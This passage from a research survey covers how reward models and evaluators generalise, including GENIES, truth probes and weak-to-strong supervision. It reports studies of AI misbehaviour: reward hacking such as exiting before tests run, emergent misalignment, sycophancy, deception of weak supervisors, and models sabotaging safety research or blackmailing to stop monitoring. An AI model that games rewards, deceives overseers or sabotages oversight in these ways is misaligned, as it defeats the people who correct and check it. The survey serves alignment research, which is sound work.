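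Different definitions of difficulty explain much of the disagreement. Many questions that are hard for people are easy for models. In MATH, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models. The strongest correlation for any human measure in any of the datasets was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. Moving from eighth-grade to college questions may therefore be a much smaller increase in difficulty for Llama-2 than the grade levels suggest. Sorting questions by their difficulty for models produces larger increases.

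The two studies also make different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy data does as well as hard data, whereas Kordi and colleagues asked whether training on one group improves on no training. On the school science questions that both studies used, Kordi and colleagues saw almost no gain from training on any group, so easy data did no worse than hard data there because neither helped much. Kordi and colleagues also had no ceiling for a given group, because the model that would have provided one was trained on all of that group's questions. Their models had already been trained to follow instructions, which probably left less for further training to bring out than in the base model that Hase and colleagues mainly used.

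Both definitions of difficulty matter to a developer. People supply the labels, so difficulty for people determines which cases have trustworthy labels. But an evaluator's success on the remaining cases depends on how hard they are for the model. If specialists struggle with a plan mainly because it is long and draws on several fields, it might be fairly easy for a model, and the results of Hase and colleagues are then the better guide. If the plan is hard for both specialists and models, the results of Kordi and colleagues are more relevant, although they trained solvers rather than evaluators.

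Models can also struggle to generalize to cases that are harder for humans. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on chess puzzles rated by how often human players solve them. The training puzzles were rated below a cutoff, which ranged from 800 to 1300, and were labeled with the correct moves. The models generally improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of about 1500. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Different definitions of difficulty therefore can't explain the whole disagreement, and the gap in difficulty between training and test cases evidently matters under either definition.

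### Labels that are wrong on the hard cases

A developer may also have labels for hard cases that are often wrong. This is the setting of the main experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which a small model labels examples for a much larger one. Their results differed a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Gap recovered, ordinary training | Most successful remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest models | Reinforcing the large model's own confidence: nearly 80% |
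| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size: higher, especially for the largest models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the responses: 10 to 20 points more |

The last remedy is to train the large model to predict the responses in the comparison data, without telling it which ones raters preferred. This makes the model more familiar with the material before it trains on the weak labels. When the researchers also stopped training at the best possible moment, the figure for reward modelling reached 30% to 40%, but they needed correct labels to find that moment.

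Burns and colleagues list the poor result on reward modelling as an open question. Part of the explanation is that the large model learns its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, the large model's true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. But stopping training at the peak added only about 5 points, so this can't be the main cause. Reward modelling also differs from the other tasks because it has no independent right answer. The "correct" labels were human preferences, and a model can't work out what a rater preferred the way it can work out the best move in a chess position.

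How well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, as well as how many. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, derives bounds on the strong model's error that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration. (A calibrated supervisor is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.) In experiments with artificial mistakes, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model improved more on its supervisor when the mistakes were hard to imitate. Both results suggest that specialists who all miss the same flaw in a plan would make worse supervisors than their average accuracy indicates, because they are confident when they are wrong and their mistake follows a pattern that a model could learn.

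However, larger models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This may not hold for human mistakes, which may be easier for future models to imitate.

### The same problem in a different form

Experimental plans differ from short answers in form as well as difficulty, and a change of form alone can prevent transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models scheduling problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to cook a dish when some steps can happen at once. If boiling potatoes takes 20 minutes, chopping onions 5, and mixing them afterwards 3, the answer is 23 minutes. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of which step must precede which, and as a Python function with its input. The same procedure solves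 all three versions.

Models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on one version of the problems (graphs, code or ordinary language) and tested on all three. Those trained on graphs or code usually did well on that same version, but did not reliably improve on the problems in ordinary language. Neither larger models nor reinforcement learning fixed this.

Training on graphs first and then on ordinary language worked much better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on graphs and then 40 on ordinary language. It solved 69.8% after 80 steps on ordinary language alone, and 43.1% when the graphs came second. By analogy, a developer could train an evaluator on many judgments of short texts, which are cheap to collect, and then on a smaller number of judgments of whole plans. However, Lin and colleagues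 trained solvers, not evaluators. They also left out larger models because those could already do the task reasonably well.

### From mathematics to soundness and honesty

The encouraging results above come mostly from mathematics, programming and exam questions, where someone can check the answers. This gives the evaluator help that it doesn't get when judging experimental plans.

The labels on easy MATH problems, such as those at level 2, are almost all correct because the answers are known, whereas specialists may disagree even about a short plan. Sun and colleagues found that weighted voting worked better than best-of-n selection, but weighted voting depends on many solutions arriving at the same answer. No two forty-page plans are the same, so the developer would have to use best-of-n selection, where a single overrated plan can win. A process reward model could check some steps of a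 plan, such as the calculation of a sample size, but it can't score a missing step.

Better models would not remove another limitation of the hard test questions, which is that people can solve even the level 5 problems. The tests therefore can't distinguish an evaluator that judges correctness from one that predicts what a competent mathematician would conclude. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of effort would let people answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

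Soundness is closer to mathematical correctness than honesty is, since soundness and correctness both concern whether a conclusion follows. A wrong solution gets the same label whether the model made a sincere mistake or worked out the right answer and withheld it. Training an evaluator on these labels therefore doesn't teach it to distinguish the two cases, even if it generalizes well to hard problems.

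## Which criterion does an evaluator actually learn?

An evaluator can do well on new topics while applying the wrong criterion. As in the two-feature example, this shows up only on pairs where the intended criterion and its substitute disagree. One such pair is a clumsily written experimental plan that has a control condition and a polished plan that lacks one. An evaluator that judges soundness would usually pick the first plan, while one that judges writing would usually pick the second. An evaluator that judges neither would be right on about half of such pairs, so a score far below 50% suggests that the evaluator is judging writing.

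### The GENIES tests

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a broad set of tests around one criterion, whether a response follows its instruction. Their evaluators chose between two responses to the same instruction. They created 69 distribution shifts, each of which pairs a source dataset for training with a different target dataset for testing. The shifts fall into eight categories:

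| Category | What changes in the target | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | The subject or task | Python programming → US history |
| Quality | Both responses are better | Very buggy code → better code |
| Difficulty | Fewer people could judge the task | Easy pattern puzzles → hard ones |
| Pretraining similarity | Instructions are less like internet text | Normal Python → Python with altered syntax |
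| Encoding | The language or format | English → Spanish |
| Context | The setting, with the same skill | Answering maths questions → writing them |
| Unwanted personas | The human-like response is the wrong one | General instructions → offers of money to disobey |
| Spurious cues | A feature of good responses no longer marks them | Good responses are shorter → good responses are longer |

The first six categories are "extreme" shifts, which Clymer and colleagues designed only to make the target very different from the source. The last two are "probing" shifts, which they designed to reveal whether an evaluator has learned particular substitutes for instruction-following.

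The main evaluator was LLaMA-30B, a language model from early 2023. Clymer and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned it by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a small number of added parameters. After training on Python instructions, the evaluator picked the right response to 84% of US history questions. It may have learned what following an instruction means in general.

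The evaluators did poorly on the probing shifts, however. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name, without capital letters, an animal that barks, even though using capitals would earn $100. Evaluators trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response that disobeyed. They also preferred answers that repeated human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction was to give inaccurate ones. The evaluator trained on Python judged correctly on only 42% of science questions where the instruction was to give a wrong answer.

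The failures depended on the training data. An evaluator trained on pattern puzzles got 13% of the questions right in a test where the intuitive answer is wrong, but it judged 94% of the pairs correctly in a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Passing a test for one substitute is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator will pass tests for the others.

### Measuring what training brought out

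Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an evaluator failed because it learned the wrong criterion or because the underlying model couldn't do the task. It also doesn't show how much of a success came from training. Clymer and colleagues therefore use three numbers. $S$ is the accuracy on the target after training on the source. $T$ is the best accuracy they could get by training on the target, which estimates what the model is capable of. $Z$ is the accuracy of a rule that needs no training and picks whichever response the language model finds more probable per token. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The two measures are

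$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

One shift goes from Python to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There $S = 0.588$, $Z = 0.407$ and $T = 0.939$, so

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{0.588}{0.939} \approx 0.63 \qquad\qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{0.588 - 0.407}{0.939} \approx 0.19$$

The evaluator achieved 63% of the model's apparent capability and did better than the probability rule. But the rule does worse than guessing on these questions, so even a coin toss would have a differential elicitation of about 0.10. The evaluator's performance gap recovered, with $Z$ as the baseline and $T$ as the ceiling, would be 0.34.

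Differential elicitation can be negative. On a test about personality traits, an evaluator trained on mathematics picked the right response in 65% of the pairs, while the probability rule, which ignores the instruction-following data, picked it in 87%.

The 84% on US history also looks less impressive by this measure. The published scores imply that the probability rule gets about two thirds of those questions right, so training on Python added only about 17 percentage points.

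### A preference for probable text

Across the 69 shifts, the evaluator tended to do well where the probability rule did well, with a correlation of 0.7. On target pairs, it agreed with the rule, picking the response to which the language model assigned higher probability, more often than it picked the response that followed the instruction (70% versus 66%).

This preference isn't built in, because the evaluator's new last layer starts with random weights, and swapping the labels for good and bad responses would have trained it to prefer the opposite. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the preference might have come from the source data, because there are many ways to disobey an instruction and only a few ways to follow it. In the source pairs for the extreme shifts, the more probable response was the right one 78% of the time.

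If so, evaluators should follow probability most closely when it worked best in training, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.2). When they trained evaluators on data where the more probable response was usually wrong, the evaluators' accuracy no longer correlated with the accuracy of always choosing the more probable response, but the correlation didn't become negative. They think it more likely that evaluators more easily pick up features common in pretraining, such as a helpful and agreeable manner, though they consider their evidence for this weak.

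Some of the preferences of newer reward models also come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each base. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

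Across all ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and ability higher, and words about relationships lower, than those built on Gemma did. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the original language models assign to these words. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, and training on more preference data removed it only slowly.

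The difference is moderate, and the ten words that Llama reward models scored highest still included more about relationships (3.7 on average) than about achievement (2.3). One-word answers are also far from realistic outputs, and a question about the greatest thing ever has no correct answer. But raters' choices leave many scores undetermined, and the base model evidently settled some of them here.

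### Two ways to compute the same reward

How a reward model computes its score also affects which features it relies on. An explicit reward model, such as the GENIES evaluator, takes the network's internal representation $h$ of a prompt and response and multiplies it by a learned list of weights $u$. An implicit reward model has no separate scoring layer. It uses the probability that the language model gives to the response:

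$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u \cdot h_{x,y} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the same model before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable. Direct preference optimisation trains a model of this kind.

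Implicit and explicit reward models can share the same language model, data and loss function, but earlier studies had found that implicit ones generalise worse. A common explanation was that an implicit model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model (98.0%), but it never produced a valid route.

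Razin and colleagues argue instead that implicit models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose the network's internal representations stay fixed, and one training step uses a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The explicit reward of another response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ then changes in proportion to

$$h_{\bar x,\bar y} \cdot (h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-})$$

The reward rises if the network represents $\bar y$ more like the preferred response than the rejected one. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so the preference carries over to different wording.

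The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share. If training makes "Yes" more probable at some point in a response, it must make the alternatives there less probable, and those may include "Sure". A response that means the same as the preferred one can therefore lose reward. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, an implicit model stays at 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't seen in training, while an explicit model can generalise if the representations have the right structure.

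In a small experiment, explicit and implicit models were trained to prefer four responses that express agreement over four that express disagreement, then tested on paraphrases of all eight. The explicit models ranked every paraphrase correctly. The implicit models ranked them correctly only about 2% of the time, so they almost always preferred disagreement when the wording changed.

Larger experiments with six language models gave a more mixed result:

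| Training data | Test | Explicit, % | Implicit, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chat | More of the same | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | More of the same | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

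Explicit models did much better than implicit ones when only the wording changed. Implicit models did better when trained on general chat and tested on mathematics and code, but Razin and colleagues don't explain why. When trained on mathematics and tested on chat and code, neither kind did much better than guessing. A developer who extends feedback from short answers to experimental plans changes both the wording and the subject, so she can't tell from these results which kind to use.

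### Reading the model's representations

A language model may represent whether a response follows the instruction even if fine-tuning teaches it to score responses on something else. Clymer and colleagues therefore tested methods that use the model's internal activations. The most successful, mass mean shift, subtracts the average activations for bad responses in the source data from the average for good ones and uses the result as a direction. Given two new responses, it picks the one whose activations lie further along that direction.

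They chose 15 of the 69 shifts to be varied and hard for ordinary fine-tuning, named this set the GENIES benchmark, and compared the methods on it. The scores are average differential elicitation, and a method that matched the model's full capability would score about 48%.

| Method | GENIES benchmark, % | Extreme shifts, % | Probing shifts, % |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass mean shift | 12 | 7 | 14 |
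| Contrast-consistent search | 4 | −20 | 16 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Random guessing | −1 | −24 | 8 |

Contrast-consistent search uses no labels. It looks for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, since if one is true the other is false.

Mass mean shift scored three times as high as fine-tuning on the benchmark, but this overstates its advantage. The benchmark's shifts were chosen because fine-tuning does badly on them, which favours any other method, and the two methods tie across all the extreme shifts. Two of the 15 shifts also account for nearly all of the lead. One is a sycophancy test, and in the other, good responses were shorter in training and longer in the test. On this second shift, fine-tuning did no better than the probability rule, which was almost always wrong. Mass mean shift was right about 60% of the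 time, so it had mostly stopped relying on length but had learned little to replace it.

Even mass mean shift performed near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the direction it finds often has little to do with following instructions.

People can judge every task in GENIES, so an evaluator could pass all of its tests by predicting human judgment. "Quirky" language models, introduced in 2023, allow a test in which the model's own answer is wrong. Researchers fine-tuned these models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and to answer truthfully otherwise. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true answers from false ones. They fitted the probes on prompts where the model was truthful, then tested them on prompts where it wasn't.

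The measure was again the share of a gap closed, here the gap between the model's AUC in untruthful contexts and its AUC in truthful ones. AUC is the chance of scoring a true answer above a false one. The best probe closed 89% of the gap, and 75% when the training questions were easy and the test questions were harder. For example, if the model's answers had an AUC of 0.2 with "Bob" and 0.9 without, closing 89% of the gap would mean an AUC of 0.82, and closing 75% would mean 0.73. A separate method, which looks for unusual internal activity, flagged untruthful answers with an AUC of 0.95.

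These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to score honesty, because the probes found correct answers that the models weren't giving. However, the researchers had trained the models to answer incorrectly when a signal was present, and the same models answered correctly without it. A model that has picked up a mistaken belief from its training data may have no correct answer for a probe to find.

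### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated GENIES on newer models. The more recent tests are narrower, and many use Llama models from 2024, which are much less capable than current ones.

Papers disagree about whether a probe for truth on one kind of question works on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that such probes generally fail on new tasks, and that models represent truth in a different direction for each task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B carried over well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lies. This failure was worse in chat models than in the base models they came from. A developer who scored honesty with an ordinary truth probe might therefore miss answers that flatter the user. A probe trained on another kind of lying, in which the usual expectations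 are inverted, had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance.

The choice of layer may explain part of the disagreement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated statements of the same kind. Probes on early layers were nearly perfect on the original statements but had an AUC of about 0 on the negated ones, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. They may have learned whether the things mentioned belong together, which matches truth in the original statements but is the opposite of truth in the negated ones. Probes on middle layers got both kinds right, a difference that could not be seen from scores on the original statements alone.

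*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the GENIES design. It tests methods that learn from easy labelled cases, and methods that use no labels, on data in which some other feature is more salient to the model than truth. In one test, each political statement had a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning, and the prompt specified which one to judge. Most methods judged political leaning whichever one the prompt specified. With online comments, they likewise judged toxicity even when the prompt specified something else.

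Canavan and colleagues also took pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one of the two at random by adding a character who agreed with it, adding punctuation, or changing its tense. These changes don't affect whether the solution is correct, but they lowered the evaluator's accuracy, and the more salient changes lowered it most. Combining labelled easy cases with unlabelled hard ones helped only partly, as did pooling several predictors. These tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answered without written reasoning, so stronger evaluators might do better.

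Salience can also help developers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels a dataset by searching for consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. The method correctly identified which of two blog posts a man had written 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for people, and was as accurate as training on the correct labels. It did no better than guessing on pairs of poems where the "better" poem was the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have inferred from its concept of a good poem.

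A few labelled examples can sometimes correct the criterion an evaluator learns. When Clymer and colleagues replaced six of 650 training examples with examples from the sycophancy test, accuracy on that test rose a lot. But an evaluator that had learned to prefer short responses still preferred them when a tenth of its training examples contradicted that preference. A developer could try this correction with a few dozen pairs of experimental plans, but only for substitute criteria she has thought of and flaws that someone can recognise.

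## Does feedback on capability carry over to alignment, and the reverse?

Capability criteria, such as soundness, concern whether the work is correct and useful. Alignment criteria, such as honesty, harmlessness and staying within instructions, concern whether the system behaves as its developers intend. A plan can be sound without being honest, or the reverse. Capability is often easier to check, since a program can run code or compare a final answer with the right one. It would be convenient if feedback on capability also improved alignment, or if a little feedback on alignment had a large effect.

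### How a combined score can hide a loss

Suppose a developer scores plans for soundness $C$ and honesty $H$, each from 0 to 1, and trains on the weighted total

$$S = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,H$$

Before training, the plans average 0.60 for soundness and 0.70 for honesty, for a total of 0.63. After training they average 0.80 and 0.40, and the total rises to 0.68 even though honesty has fallen by 0.30. With the same gain in soundness, the total would still have risen if honesty had fallen by 0.46. If honesty has a larger weight, it takes a larger gain in soundness to offset the same loss of honesty, but the total can still rise while honesty falls. A minimum honesty score would prevent this trade-off, if the developer can measure honesty separately.

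The same thing happens with real scores. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) used an accuracy evaluator to choose each next step in solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.80, while a language model's rating of how engaging the solutions were fell from 0.51 to 0.46. The average of the two scores still rose, from 0.60 to 0.63. Engagement isn't an alignment criterion, but an average would hide a fall in honesty in the same way.

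### Does alignment generalise further than capability?

A common worry in AI safety is that capability will carry over to new situations but alignment won't, leaving a system that competently pursues the wrong thing. The argument for the opposite view is that alignment mostly requires judging which outcomes are good, which is easier than bringing them about.

Many reward models consist of one small layer on top of a language model. One argument takes this as evidence that values are easy to extract once a network has learned about the world. But the layer can be small because the network beneath it does most of the computation, and an easily fitted layer may still learn the wrong criterion, as the GENIES evaluators often did. Burns and colleagues also found that models generalised worse from weak labels in reward modelling than in language tasks.

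Another supposed advantage of an evaluator is that it can be more cautious than an agent. It can give a low score to any output it is unsure about, whereas an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar gets nothing done. This works only if the evaluator can detect which outputs it can't judge reliably, and an ordinary reward model scores any text without indicating when the score is unreliable.

The argument also draws on everyday experience, in which people fail to achieve good outcomes more often than they fail to recognise them, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. But a child is the authority on what she wants, and nobody has that authority on whether a measurement would detect an effect. People also undercount errors of judgment, because they don't record a bad outcome as a failure when everyone mistakes it for a good one.

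The argument is more convincing about what a model knows than about how it scores or behaves. People write a lot about their values, so a language model has plenty of material to learn them from. It can probably predict what people would approve of in many situations that no rater has judged. But several experiments described below suggest that its scores and behavior may not reflect that knowledge.

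### Is judging easier than producing?

The argument depends mainly on the premise that judging work is easier than producing it, which is usually true of solutions to mathematics problems. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that the difference is larger in creative work, which has to be new as well as good. However, a judge of creative work is only approximate, so using its verdicts to choose between pieces raises the expected quality but does not guarantee a good choice.

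Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to tell correct responses from incorrect ones while its probability of writing a correct one rises by no more than a constant factor. A model that was very unlikely to write a correct response before training can therefore remain very unlikely to write one afterward.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested the premise on factual knowledge by teaching eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could state it, and when they were later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state it before they lost the ability to confirm it. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed the old one. An evaluator with this fault could approve a plan that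 relies on an outdated finding.

Results on exam questions support the premise less well. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models either answer a question freely or judge each of its multiple-choice options separately. The models did about equally well at both, although the smaller ones did worse at judging. But the judging test was strict, because a model got credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. A judge with an independent 95% chance of being right about each option would get credit on only about 60% of ten-option questions.

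Another of their comparisons avoids this difficulty. They asked a large model, DeepSeek-V3, to grade another model's answers to hard mathematics problems. When it was given the correct answer, its agreement with the true grades was 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without the correct answer, which an evaluator of new experimental plans also lacks, agreement was 0.72.

Chandak and colleagues also explain why producing is sometimes easier than judging. When there are many acceptable outputs, a producer needs to find only one, but a judge has to classify whatever it receives. For example, anyone can draw two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to tell whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure. Similarly, a model might easily write a modest plan that is clearly sound, but its evaluator would also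 have to score ambitious plans.

The reverse of the premise is probably true for honesty. An honest model only has to report what it believes, but an evaluator can't see those beliefs directly.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given answer from the usually harder task of listing every acceptable answer. A developer who can recognise an honest plan may still write a rubric that rejects some honest plans.

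### Errors where the supervisor cannot see them

When two objectives conflict, training that improves performance on one may somewhat reduce performance on the other. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the weak-to-strong set-up of Burns and colleagues to study whether a weak supervisor would notice the resulting errors.

The target criterion was harmlessness. Yang and colleagues trained a weak model on 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of responses, had it label 4,000 more, and trained a strong model on those labels. They counted a test case as known to a model if the model, after training on correct labels, gave the right choice a probability of at least 0.75. This gives four areas:

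| | Known to the weak supervisor | Unknown to the weak supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Known to the strong model** | The supervisor can notice an error | The strong model can be right, but the supervisor cannot notice an error |
| **Unknown to the strong model** | The supervisor can notice an error | Neither model is reliable |

They then added a conflicting objective. In one version, training pushed the strong model further towards the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, the model also learned from 4,000 comparisons of helpfulness. Some cases that the model had judged correctly when trained only for harmlessness now came out wrong. Yang and colleagues call this loss the conflict tax. Their deception score is the share of it in the top right-hand area:

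$$\text{DS} = \frac{\text{newly wrong cases known only to the strong model}}{\text{all newly wrong cases}}$$

If the second objective causes 200 errors and 80 of them are in that area, the score is 0.4. When the models were evaluators, all the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as supervisor. The score rose as the gap in ability widened. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained policies on the weak model's choices without showing them its confidence.

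"Deception" is a misleading name for this quantity. The models only ranked responses they were given, and the score doesn't test whether the strong model represents what its supervisor knows, let alone intends to exploit it. A positive score isn't evidence of selection either, because errors scattered at random would give a score of 0.3 if the area contained 30% of the cases that could go wrong.

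Yang and colleagues partly address this. With the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, the score grew faster than the area as the strong models improved. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive weaker ones. A simpler explanation is that the supervisor's labels are uncertain or wrong in cases it doesn't know, so the strong model learns the right choice less firmly there, and a second objective changes its choice in those cases first.

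This explanation also fits the results of two attempted remedies. Training only on the weak model's correct and confident labels didn't help, and it would have left the strong model with few or no labels in the unknown area. Passing the labels through a model of intermediate ability, which presumably made them more accurate, lowered the score somewhat.

The result matters to a developer even if no model is deceiving anyone. Suppose she trains an evaluator on specialists' verdicts about whether plans are sound and on users' preferences for readable plans. If the two kinds of feedback conflict, the evaluator may lose accuracy mostly on plans that the specialists can't judge, so spot checks by the specialists would miss much of the loss.

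### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Training can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they named emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The model apparently generalized from the bad faith implied by the undisclosed flaws.

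Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any subject made it broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

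They got the same effect with reinforcement learning when they trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Accuracy is a capability criterion, so here feedback on capability carried over to alignment and made it worse.

This is a concern for a developer whose raters prefer plans that only look sound. But Wang and colleagues' grader rewarded errors consistently, while ordinary raters are right much of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests with a mix of correct and incorrect answers, the amount of misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. Fine-tuning on text written by people produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

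The usual explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad answers makes the villainous characters more prominent. Wang and colleagues found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a toxic persona. Adding it to the activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening one of them could make a well-behaved model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination. (Such percentages depend on a judge's threshold. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for example, discards incoherent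 answers and counts the rest as misaligned if GPT-4o rates their agreement with human values below 30 out of 100.)

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes these explanations because they rely on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internals and on particular training sets. The objection is reasonable, since showing that a feature can produce the behaviour doesn't show that the feature is the whole cause.

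The misalignment was easy to undo, at least in this setting. Wang and colleagues removed it from a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 benign examples.

### Spread from reward hacking

Developers can reward bad code by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training. They gave models factual knowledge about such tricks, then trained them by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks were possible. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also started to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

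The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but its other conduct stays much the same. This is plausibly because cheating with permission doesn't suggest a dishonest character, just as writing insecure code for teaching doesn't.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built a smaller version with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model blackmails someone to stop a monitoring system and whether it frames a colleague for misconduct. Runs that learned to cheat became more misaligned, with final scores between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. With inoculation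 prompting, the cheating models scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

The evidence is mixed. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks produced no broad misalignment, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then endorsed this view, even when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. A model's stated view of a criterion can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will affect its behavior, which weakens the argument from knowledge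 of values.

### Good conduct can spread too

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested the opposite case at OpenAI. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model turned these descriptions into realistic conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good response. They trained one model with these conversations in place of 5% of its usual reinforcement learning data, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training.

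The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of alignment and benefit, by 9.1 percentage points on average over all 53. It did significantly worse on three. In a stricter test, the 5% contained only conversations about health, and the evaluations had nothing to do with health. The model trained this way did better on 17 of 19. Four of the results were:

| Evaluation (higher is better) | Ordinary training, % | Health conversations added, % |
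| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| Questions about alignment | 94.0 | 98.3 |
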